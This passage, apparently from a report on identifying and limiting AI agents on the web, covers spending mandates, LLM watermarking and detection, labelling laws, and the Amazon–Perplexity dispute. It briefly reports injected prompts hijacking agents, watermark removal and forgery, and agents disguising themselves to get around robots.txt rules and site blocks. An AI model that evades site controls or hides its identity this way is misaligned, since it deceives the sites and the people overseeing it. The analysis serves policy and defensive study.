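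There are two main ways to narrow a token. The assistant can ask a central server for a more limited one, which makes cancellation easier but adds a delay at each step. Or it can add the restriction itself, without contacting anyone, if the token is of a suitable type. One such type is the macaroon, which relies on a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

- The issuer has a secret key k and gives the assistant a token with the check value t₀ = H(k, token number).
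- The assistant adds the restriction r, "at most $800", and computes t₁ = H(t₀, r). It gives the helper the token number, r and t₁, but not t₀.
- The issuer, which knows k, can repeat both calculations and confirm that the result is t₁.

The helper can add more restrictions in the same way. It can't remove the $800 limit, because it would need t₀, which nobody can work out from t₁.

Limiting each token does not limit total spending. With $800 left, the assistant might start one helper for the hotel and another for a rental car, and give each a limit of $800. Neither token exceeds the assistant's own authority, but together the helpers can spend $1,600. Preventing this requires a running balance. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a service that reserves the amount against the overall limit before issuing a credential for a single transaction. The service checks the balance and reserves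 the amount in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use the same $800.

Cancellation is harder because a token that the assistant narrowed offline may still work after the user calls off the trip, since the helper doesn't need to contact the issuer. South describes revocation as largely unsolved in such systems and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token that is valid for one booking limits the damage possible before the cancellation arrives.

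The standards for agent IDs, delegated authority and declared intent are unfinished. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a July 2026 draft, counts several dozen individual proposals on parts of the problem. The IETF's OAuth group did not receive an explicit mandate to work on agents acting for users until June 2026.

### Cloudflare's Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) argues that an agent running in the cloud is an intermediary that hides the user from the site. Rijo reports that the post lists 14 resulting problems, including disputed purchases, and argues that websites bear nearly all the costs.

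Cloudflare bases its remedy on what it calls the Intermediation Principle. The relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security responsibilities, should stay the same when an agent comes between them. The Lisbon hotel should therefore be able to recognise a returning guest who books through an assistant, and hold that guest to account, as if the guest had booked directly. The operator should also be accountable, because an agent can do things no user could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

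The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity, which makes sense because sites have different needs. A hotel that wants to bar one abusive customer needs only a code that stays the same from visit to visit, like the coded user number that Cloudflare introduced the same month. A car rental company needs a name and a driving licence.

Cloudflare announced a coalition, also called Trusted Agent Delegation, to take these ideas to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that the company did not name the members. The proposal mainly covers agents hosted in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and deals separately with agents on a user's own computer. Cloudflare argues that the matter is urgent because sites will no longer be able to block intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents. Its post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for that change. Cloudflare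 also sells the controls that it recommends in the meantime.

### Declared intent and the evil bit

A site might want to know what a visitor plans to do, regardless of who it is. An agent could include a line such as "purpose: comparing prices for a customer" in its request and sign it. The signature would show who made the statement, but not whether it is true. A rival's scraper could sign the same line. Even an honest agent's statement can be wrong if the agent misunderstood its user, or if an injected prompt changes its behaviour after it signs.

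RFC 3514 is a well-known joke that takes declared intent to its logical extreme. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, published it on 1 April 2003 in the same series as the internet's real standards. It assigned a meaning to the one unused bit in the header of every data packet on the internet. Attackers were to set the bit to 1 to show evil intent, and everyone else was to leave it at 0. Firewalls had to drop packets marked 1 and were forbidden to drop those marked 0.

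Asking senders to mark hostile packets with a 1 and all others with a 0 fails because the firewall blocks packets marked 1, so every attacker chooses 0. If 5% of packets are hostile, 5% of the packets marked 0 will be hostile too, and the mark doesn't help the firewall identify them. The same is true of any declaration that takes no effort to make, that nobody can check, and that brings better treatment.

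Declarations can still help parties that want to cooperate. If a crawler truthfully declares that it collects text for AI training, the publisher can refuse it or ask for payment. A signed declaration also gives the site evidence if it proves false, which may deter an operator with a reputation to lose but won't deter one who has just registered a domain and has no reputation yet.

### Turning intent into a limit

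Payment schemes largely avoid this problem by recording what the user has allowed and checking each order against it. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user's permission takes the form of a signed statement called a mandate. When Google introduced AP2 in 2025, a user who was present could approve an exact basket of goods, and a user who would be away could sign instructions in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. In the Lisbon case, a mandate for the hotel would have led to this comparison:

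| | Mandate | Helper's order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Hotel room in Lisbon, 11–14 December | Hotel room in Lisbon, 11–14 December | Pass |
| Amount | At most $800 | $1,100 | Fail |
| Time | Before 16:00 UTC on 4 December | 15:20 UTC on 4 December | Pass |

The payment fails because one of the comparisons fails. Nobody has to work out whether the helper was careless, hijacked or dishonest.

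*Provable Authority* describes two further protections in AP2. A digest ties each mandate to the exact contents of the transaction. Each mandate is also tied to a key, and whoever presents the mandate must prove they hold that key, so a stolen copy is useless without it. Other researchers have proposed additions to AP2 that would ensure a mandate works only once, even if two copies arrive at the same time.

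Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, like Mastercard's Agent Pay, uses Web Bot Auth to help merchants distinguish approved agents from malicious bots, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*. The Web Bot Auth signature identifies the agent but doesn't limit how much it can spend. According to Cloudflare's *Agentic Commerce*, the user approves each transaction in the agent's own app, and the card network then checks that the merchant and amount match that approval.

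A limit protects the user better than a stated purpose because it still works when what the agent says about itself is false. If a hijacked agent has free use of a card with $10,000 of credit, the user can lose all of it, but under the mandate above the user can lose at most $800. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the user before anything important, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. These measures protect a service even when an agent offers no evidence of who sent it.

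The result depends on who writes the limit. A sample request in *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another draft, contains a rule that allows a transaction only if the amount is 50 or less. A computer can check that rule without judgement, but the agent proposes it and a server has to approve it. If the assistant turns "a weekend in Lisbon for $1,500" into a rule that allows $1,500 per person, the system will enforce the wrong limit. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that the user sign the permitted scope and time window with their own key before the agent starts, and that the record be published in a log that nobody can edit. This removes the need to trust the operator, but the user still has to read the terms before signing. South warns that people who face thousands of such requests will approve them by reflex.

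A mandate also can't prevent a bad purchase within its terms, such as a $780 room next to a building site. It covers only what someone can measure at the time of the transaction. A bank can compare the charge with the authorized amount before it releases the money, but a publisher can't check in advance what an agent will do with an article after reading it.

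## Watermarks and what unmarked content shows

Suppose a travel site receives a 200-word review of a hotel in Lisbon and wants to know whether an AI model wrote it. A signature on the request can't settle this, because it shows only which key holder sent the request. A watermark sometimes can, because it is a pattern that a model leaves in the text, images or sound it produces, and software can detect it later.

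A watermark stays in content when somebody copies it, so it shows what made the content but not who is sending it. If a guest asks a chatbot for a review and pastes it into the form by hand, the review carries a watermark even though the visitor is a person. An agent can also post a review that the guest wrote, which has no watermark. Much of what agents do on websites, such as clicking a button or choosing dates, produces no content to watermark.

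A watermark works only if the company that provides the model adds it and everyone who handles the content afterwards leaves it in.

### Counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), proposed a small change to this procedure:

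- The software combines a secret key with the preceding token and feeds the result to a random number generator.
- It uses the random numbers to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, which might each contain half the tokens.
- It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model then picks as usual.

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", and that "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance of coming next. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and δ is 2, the odds of "grey" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 88%. The lists change with the preceding word, so after a different word "overcast" may have the advantage.

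The change has little effect where only one word fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Mathematica" is red and every alternative is green, the combined probability of the alternatives rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. A stricter version bans red tokens, which makes any text of 16 tokens or more detectable but would force the model to get Newton's title wrong about half the time.

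The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and computes a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If each word of the review is one token and γ is one half, chance alone would make about 100 of the 200 words green, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 140 green words, z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000, so the detector reports a watermark.

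| Text | Words | Green words | z | Watermark found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's full review | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Its opening sentences alone | 40 | 28 | 2.5 | No |
| The AI's review after the guest replaces every fourth word | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | No |
| A review written by a person | 200 | 103 | 0.4 | No |

The opening sentences have the same share of green words as the full review, 70%, but a text with that share must be longer than 100 words to pass the detector's threshold. In the edited review, the guest replaced 50 of the 200 words. Each replacement also changed the green list for the next word, so 100 words are now green only as often as expected by chance.

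Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but would also flag more human writing. The threshold sets the false alarm rate but not the rate of missed watermarks, which also depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words (*BiMark*, 2025). Even the false alarm rate is approximate, since *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that z-scores produce more false positives than the theory predicts.

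### Claude's watermark

Anthropic began to watermark the text of its Claude models in 2026, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would do, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes how the watermark replaces that number with one derived from a key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can then check whether the word choices match it. The method does not favour a list of words, so Claude picks a word such as "grey" about as often as before.

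This watermark has similar limits. It is sparse in factual passages and most code, and hard to detect in short texts. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a guest's review, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. The watermark contains no information about the user, so the travel site could not use it to block a guest who posts fake reviews.

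The travel site probably couldn't run the test anyway. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which lists models released as late as November 2026, the detector is open only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Restricting access makes the watermark harder to remove, because someone with unlimited use of the detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. But it also means most sites can't tell marked text from unmarked.

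### Signed provenance metadata

Anthropic and many other companies use an open standard called C2PA for files such as images. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that creates a file attaches a content credential, a small signed note about where the file came from. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the same standard.

If the guest adds an AI-generated picture of the hotel pool to the review, the site can read its credential with any C2PA tool, without a secret key. The check relies on a signature, as in Web Bot Auth, so the site gets a definite result instead of a probability. But the signature covers the file's history, not the request that delivers it, so anyone can send the picture on with its credential intact.

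A credential is also much easier to lose than a watermark. Taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or saving it again can remove the credential. TechInformed reports, citing C2PA's explanation, that the standard makes tampering evident but does not prevent removal of the metadata. One remedy is to combine the credential with an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint of the image. If someone strips the metadata, a tool can then use either one to find a copy of the credential stored elsewhere.

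### Why a missing mark proves little

A missing mark is evidence of human origin only to the extent that AI content usually carries a detectable one. Short passages, editing and lost metadata all reduce the share of AI content with a detectable mark. Some AI text never had a watermark. A person who runs a downloadable model on their own computer controls the step that picks each word and can leave the watermark out. Claude models released before August 2026 had no watermark at first. Anthropic has since added it to many of them, but several may not carry it reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is. A detector for Claude's watermark also can't find another company's, because the keys differ.

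Failing to detect a watermark doesn't show that a model lacks one. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine without the key whether Claude models were watermarked. The test asks a model to copy a sentence that contains a number and then choose one of four words, such as fruit names. Because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the number should shift the choice in a consistent way.

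Ten initial versions of the test detected nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on a small open model showed how this could happen. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a run of tokens has already occurred. If the software also counts occurrences in the user's prompt, and the prompt contains the number, the model's choice of fruit is unmarked. The watermark is still active elsewhere, but the test checks only the choice of fruit. Desyatirikov doesn't know whether Claude's software works this way.

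A redesigned test did produce a clear shift. The probability that Fable would choose a particular word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others. An open model without a watermark also shifted by 59 points. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models and one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's.

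The presence of a watermark can also mislead. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62.0% success rate for forged watermarks against one scheme, PF-Watermark. Such forgery could make a review written by a guest look AI-generated.

### How people read a missing label

Readers can't see a watermark or a credential, so they learn of it only if a platform shows a label. Labels on some items can also change how people judge the items without labels.

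Pennycook and colleagues named this the "implied truth effect" in a 2020 paper on warnings attached to false news headlines. In one of their experiments, about 1,500 Americans decided which headlines they would consider sharing. A control group saw no warnings and would have shared about 30% of the false headlines. A second group saw a "FALSE" stamp on some of the false headlines, and would have shared about 16% of the stamped ones but about 36% of the unstamped false ones. They apparently took the missing stamp as a sign that someone had checked the headline. Another experiment, with more than 5,000 participants, found the same pattern in how accurate people thought the headlines were.

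A third group in the sharing experiment also saw "TRUE" stamps on some of the true headlines. In this group, sharing of unstamped false headlines fell to about 27%, slightly below the control group. With both stamps in use, a headline without one was more obviously unchecked. Explaining the labelling policy seems to help less. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews earlier work on labels, reports that the implied truth effect persists when participants know how the labelling works.

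An AI label indicates the origin of content, not its accuracy, so these results may not carry over. The most direct test is *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a survey experiment with more than 1,300 participants in the United States and the EU. Participants judged true and false claims accompanied by AI-generated or human-made images. Labels on the AI images made both true and false claims less believable. When labels were in use, participants also found false claims with human-made images more credible. Those images were correctly left unlabeled, but participants seem to have treated the missing label as support for the claim.

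Studies that compare a labelled item with an unlabelled one can't detect this kind of spillover. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed a news article about a proposed policy to a random sample of about 3,900 British adults. Half saw a label stating that AI had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but didn't change support for the policy. Because each participant read only one article, the experiment shows how people react to a label but not what they infer from a missing label when other items have one.

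The eye-tracking paper also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles that humans had written. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

The wording of a label affects how people respond to the content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts.

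### Marking laws at the end of 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and those already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A voluntary code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking. Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed it.

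Some unmarked AI output is legal. The European Commission excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from the marking requirement. The Act also exempts systems that only help with editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied, as the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The article adds that the EU is still drafting common technical standards for the marks. Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to label some content visibly. They must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

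California's AI Transparency Act requires images, video and audio to contain a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. It does not require marks in text. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, according to the amending law, SB 1000, published by CalMatters. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking the disclosure. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

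SB 1000 took effect on 30 September 2026. It extended the act from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generative AI system publicly accessible in California, with exceptions for some video games and, until 2029, for assistive technology. It also ended the duty to offer users a visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

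The EU rules also apply to agents. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises them, developers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and to identify the person they act for. Agents must do this at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation. The duty covers agents that deal with people or are reasonably likely to. An agent that messages the hotel's receptionist is clearly covered, but it is less clear what the rule requires of one that only fills in the booking form.

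## Why honest agents send no signal

Some honest agents have no way to identify themselves. Others send a signal that fails on the way, or run inside the user's own browser, where a site can't tell them from the user. Still others could identify themselves but don't, to protect the user's privacy or because they expect the site to refuse them. In all these cases, the site may receive an ordinary unsigned request.

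### Missing and failed signatures

An agent can sign its requests only if its operator has built signing into it. In April 2026, Cloudflare said that it, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services sign requests from their platforms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, had found that most did not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they were AI.

Meta began signing requests later. Its assistant Muse, launched in September 2026, browses and shops from cloud servers and at first did not identify itself. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signed requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers starting around 12 October, without any announcement from Meta. On 30 October Segura still saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, though he gave no count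 or percentage. He concluded that sites still need detection to recognise the unsigned ones. DataDome sells detection and so has an interest in that conclusion, but at the end of October Meta's own documentation described only checks based on IP addresses, not signatures.

During this rollout, two customers could give Muse the same task, and one request might carry a signature while the other did not. The difference came from Meta's engineering schedule, not from either customer's intentions.

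A signal can also fail after the agent sends it, because of clock errors, broken key directories or inconsistent naming. Segura suspects that Meta's first signed requests carried the name Meta-ExternalTest in the User-Agent header. Meta's public list of its automated visitors doesn't include that name, so a site that relied on the list would not have recognised the requests as Meta's.

### Agents inside the user's browser

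Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and works much like Chrome, but it has an optional agent, the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as it would for any customer.
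2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the user's browser, which requests the next page.

Amazon receives requests only from the user's own browser, with the user's IP address and often from the user's account, so there is no separate visitor that could identify itself.

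Signing is awkward for such an agent. If Perplexity put its private key into every copy of Comet, any user could extract the key and sign requests in Perplexity's name. Perplexity's servers could sign each request instead, but this would slow down browsing and give Perplexity a complete record of the pages the agent opens. Giving each copy its own key would avoid these problems, but the Web Bot Auth draft advises against personal keys because they could be used to track people.

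Comet could still identify itself without a signature by naming the Assistant in the User-Agent header, but Perplexity decided against this. Smith places that decision at the core of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and notes that the header would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026. Customers who sent it shopping saw a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

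A signature would have addressed only one of these complaints. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, and it argued that services buying from other businesses need their consent, just as food delivery apps need consent from restaurants. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined. Meta began signing requests about three weeks after the block, but there is no public evidence that the block led it to do so.

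Other sites turned agents away that autumn. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a report by The Verge, lists most of the cases below. The Walmart case and Delta's own account come from InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026).

| Site | What happened | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Muse can't shop, and users report the same of xAI's Grok, OpenAI's dots and an agent called Instinct | Yes for Muse, unconfirmed for the others |
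| JPMorgan Chase | The bank keeps agents out of customer accounts | Yes, for security |
| Charles Schwab | The broker keeps agents out of customer accounts | Yes, for security |
| Yelp | Only agents that pay for a data licence may use the site | Yes |
| Delta Air Lines | Agents can't book tickets for users | Disputed |
| Cars.com and Amtrak | Users report that agents which used to work no longer do | Unknown |
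| Walmart | Security checks stopped Muse | No |

JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, gave the bank's reasons in October. He said some agents log in with the customer's own credentials and read the screen to move money, which he called unsafe. He also said customers who hand over their credentials may be liable for what the agent does. He objects to the method of access, so his objection would apply equally to an agent that identified itself.

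Delta's case shows how hard it can be to tell from outside why an agent fails on a site. The Verge reported that the airline was preventing agents from booking. InternetUA reports that Delta did not confirm deliberately blocking any agents and said only that it has no booking integration for outside ones. An agent that gets stuck on Delta's site may have run into a ban on agents, a general bot filter or a page it can't operate.

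Walmart plainly blocked Muse by accident. Like Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, it had agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but its bot checks stopped Muse anyway. The company said it had not designed the checks for that purpose, and they evidently did not take the agreement into account. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects such errors to affect people too, because sites that tighten their filters will ask more visitors to prove they are not robots.

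Neely also reports that Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a site that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer using it. Some sellers seem to agree. Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents, and Amazon runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites.

### When declaring brings refusal

In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules against two more of OpenAI's bots, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Amazon had already barred GPTBot, which collects training data. These rules would not have applied if OpenAI had presented its bots as Chrome browsers.

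A simple model shows when an operator gains by declaring its agent. Let v be the value of getting in, and let r be the probability that the site refuses an agent that declares itself. If the agent is silent, the site detects and refuses it with probability d, and being caught costs the operator a further amount c, such as legal fees or a damaged reputation. The expected gains are

declaring: (1 − r)v

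silence: (1 − d)v − dc

Declaring is therefore better only if r < d(1 + c/v).

| Chance of detection (d) | Cost of being caught (c) | Declaring pays if sites refuse fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | nothing | 20% of declared agents |
| 20% | twice the value of the visit | 60% of declared agents |
| 80% | nothing | 80% of declared agents |

If a site refuses every declared agent, r is 1. With a 20% chance of detection, an agent does better by staying silent unless the harm to it from being caught is at least four times the value of the visit. Many sites failed to stop DataDome's test visitors, so detection may well be that weak on much of the web.

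The model also helps explain who signs. Cloudflare observes that some large crawlers identify themselves because their operators value predictable access more than anonymity, while other operators avoid identifying themselves because they expect to be blocked, want anonymity or act for end users. Most sites want a search engine to visit, so r is low for its crawler. Even an honest shopping assistant faces a much higher r if it skips a site's advertisements and recommendations.

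*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes to lower r for agents that follow a site's rules. A site would list the interactions it allows in a file called agent-permissions.json, and could then concentrate its blocking on agents that break the rules. The paper suggests that many agents would comply if they had the opportunity, as major search crawlers comply with robots.txt. This is a conjecture, and the incentive to comply is missing at a site whose file permits nothing useful. The paper acknowledges that some sites will not want to offer access in exchange for compliance.

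### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Perplexity was in a dispute over undeclared visits before Amazon sued it. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the company of getting around sites' instructions to its crawlers to stay away. Cloudflare had registered new domains, barred all bots from them in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity's search service about them. The service returned details of their content. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, other requests that looked like Chrome on a Mac arrived from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

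Perplexity replied that its software had fetched pages because users had just asked questions about them. It argued that this was not crawling and that robots.txt rules for crawlers should not apply. It also said that Cloudflare had attributed to it traffic from other customers of Browserbase, a remote browser service.

The first reply concerns what a site may demand, which Cloudflare's experiment can't settle. The second concerns facts, and if the visitors had signed their requests, the site could have distinguished Perplexity's requests from those of Browserbase's other customers. The experiment with the new domains is harder to explain as misattribution, because Perplexity's own service displayed their content.

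### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Comet Assistant's User-Agent header after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

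Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that agents pose risks to customers because they can act inside password-protected accounts, and therefore demands that they "transparently identify themselves". Perplexity answered that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting the "pervasive advertising" that users were trying to avoid.

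A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court found it unlikely that Perplexity had done so. It reasoned in three steps:

- The law applies to persons, and the Assistant is a tool.
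- Access means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers.
- The party that enters Amazon's system is therefore the user, with the Assistant's help.

The court added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

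Smith limits the ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts in the record, and leaves Amazon free to regulate its store through its terms of service. Perplexity therefore did not win a right to send undeclared agents wherever it likes. The reasoning may not protect Muse, because Muse browses from cloud servers, not the customer's machine. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, also reads the ruling as applying only to agents that run on the shopper's own computer.

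Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This could be very important because the August ruling depends on how Comet and those servers work. The main dispute was still unresolved in early November.

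### What identification reveals about the user

Privacy would be a reason to send no signal even if every site welcomed agents. Flanagan imagines people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, because they are managing an illness, or because they are looking for new work and don't want their current clients to know. A record of visits to airline websites reveals little about a traveller, but an agent's instructions might reveal the traveller's medical condition, spending limit and plans for a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

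The privacy risk grows if several sites can recognize the same agent, because they can then combine what each has learned. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the operator, so it doesn't single out one customer of a large assistant. But when someone runs their own agent on a home computer, every signature points to that person. The most privacy-conscious users are likely to be among those who run their own software.

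Flanagan notes that a site can learn that a visitor is an agent without learning whose agent it is. An anonymous credential does this by using cryptography to prove that the holder belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is.

### Privacy Pass and blind signatures

The most widely used system of this kind is Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare has supported since 2019. An attester first checks something about the visitor, such as that they have solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for bots. An issuer then signs a token, which the visitor can later give to a site instead of solving another puzzle. Visitors redeem billions of these tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mainly through privacy relay services, which hide their users' IP addresses.

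With an ordinary signature, the issuer could record each token and recognise it when a site redeemed it. Privacy Pass prevents this with methods such as a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. The small RSA keys from the earlier example, public key (33, 3) and private key 7, are enough to show how:

- The visitor's software creates a token whose digest is 4 and picks a random blinding number, 2. It multiplies 4 by 2³ and sends the result, 32, to the issuer.
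- The issuer signs 32 by raising it to the power 7 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The remainder happens to be 32 again, and the issuer sends it back.
- The software divides by the blinding number and gets 16. This is a valid signature for 4, because 16³ leaves a remainder of 4.

This works because raising 2³ to the power 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so the final division removes the blinding number. When the token is used at a site, the issuer sees 4 and 16 but has recorded only 32. It can't match them, because some other token would also have produced 32 with a different blinding number.

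Cloudflare lists several limits of these tokens. Each token works once, so an agent that makes thousands of requests needs thousands of tokens. If an issuer gives a visitor 100 tokens and the visitor misbehaves after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Sites also have no way to report back on the quality of an issuer's tokens, which makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication

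Eric Rescorla, who had questioned the aims of Web Bot Auth at the Montréal meeting, proposed an anonymous alternative with R. L. Barnes of Cisco. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, their IETF draft of July 2026, adds two parties between the agent and the site. An "anchor" vets operators, and a "moderator", which the site can run itself, checks credentials for the site.

Suppose the operator of assistant.example wants its agent to visit shop.example.

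1. **Registration.** The operator applies to an anchor. The anchor applies its published policy, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. **Endorsement.** The anchor gives the operator a signed statement that it has passed. The anchor knows exactly who holds this endorsement.
3. **Proof.** On its first visit to the shop, the agent does not show the endorsement. It sends the shop's moderator a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the moderator that the agent holds a valid endorsement from that anchor and reveals nothing else in it.
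4. **Duplicate check.** The proof includes a number called a nullifier, which is tied to the endorsement, the moderator's domain and the current time window. If the agent applies twice in one window, the same number appears twice and the moderator refuses the second application. At another site the number is different, so the two sites can't use it to link the visits.
5. **Credential.** The moderator issues an anonymous credential with a limit, say 100 requests. It has to set the same limit for every agent from that anchor, because it can't tell them apart.
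6. **Requests.** The credential works like a prepaid balance. With each request the agent proves that it has credit left and receives a fresh credential for the remainder, so the moderator can enforce the limit without linking the requests.

The system uses two kinds of proof because the one in step 3 is flexible but takes a lot of computation. The agent computes that proof once for each site and time window, then uses a credential that takes less computation for everything after that.

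| Party | What it knows | What it can't tell from the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Who the operator is and that it passed | Which sites the agent visits |
| Moderator | Which anchor vetted the visitor, and that the visitor has not already applied | Which of the anchor's operators it is |
| Site | That an approved agent within its limit sent the request | Whether the same agent has visited before |

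The agent could also hide which anchor endorsed it by proving only that the endorsement comes from one of several anchors with equivalent policies. The moderator would then apply one limit to all of them.

### What the site gives up

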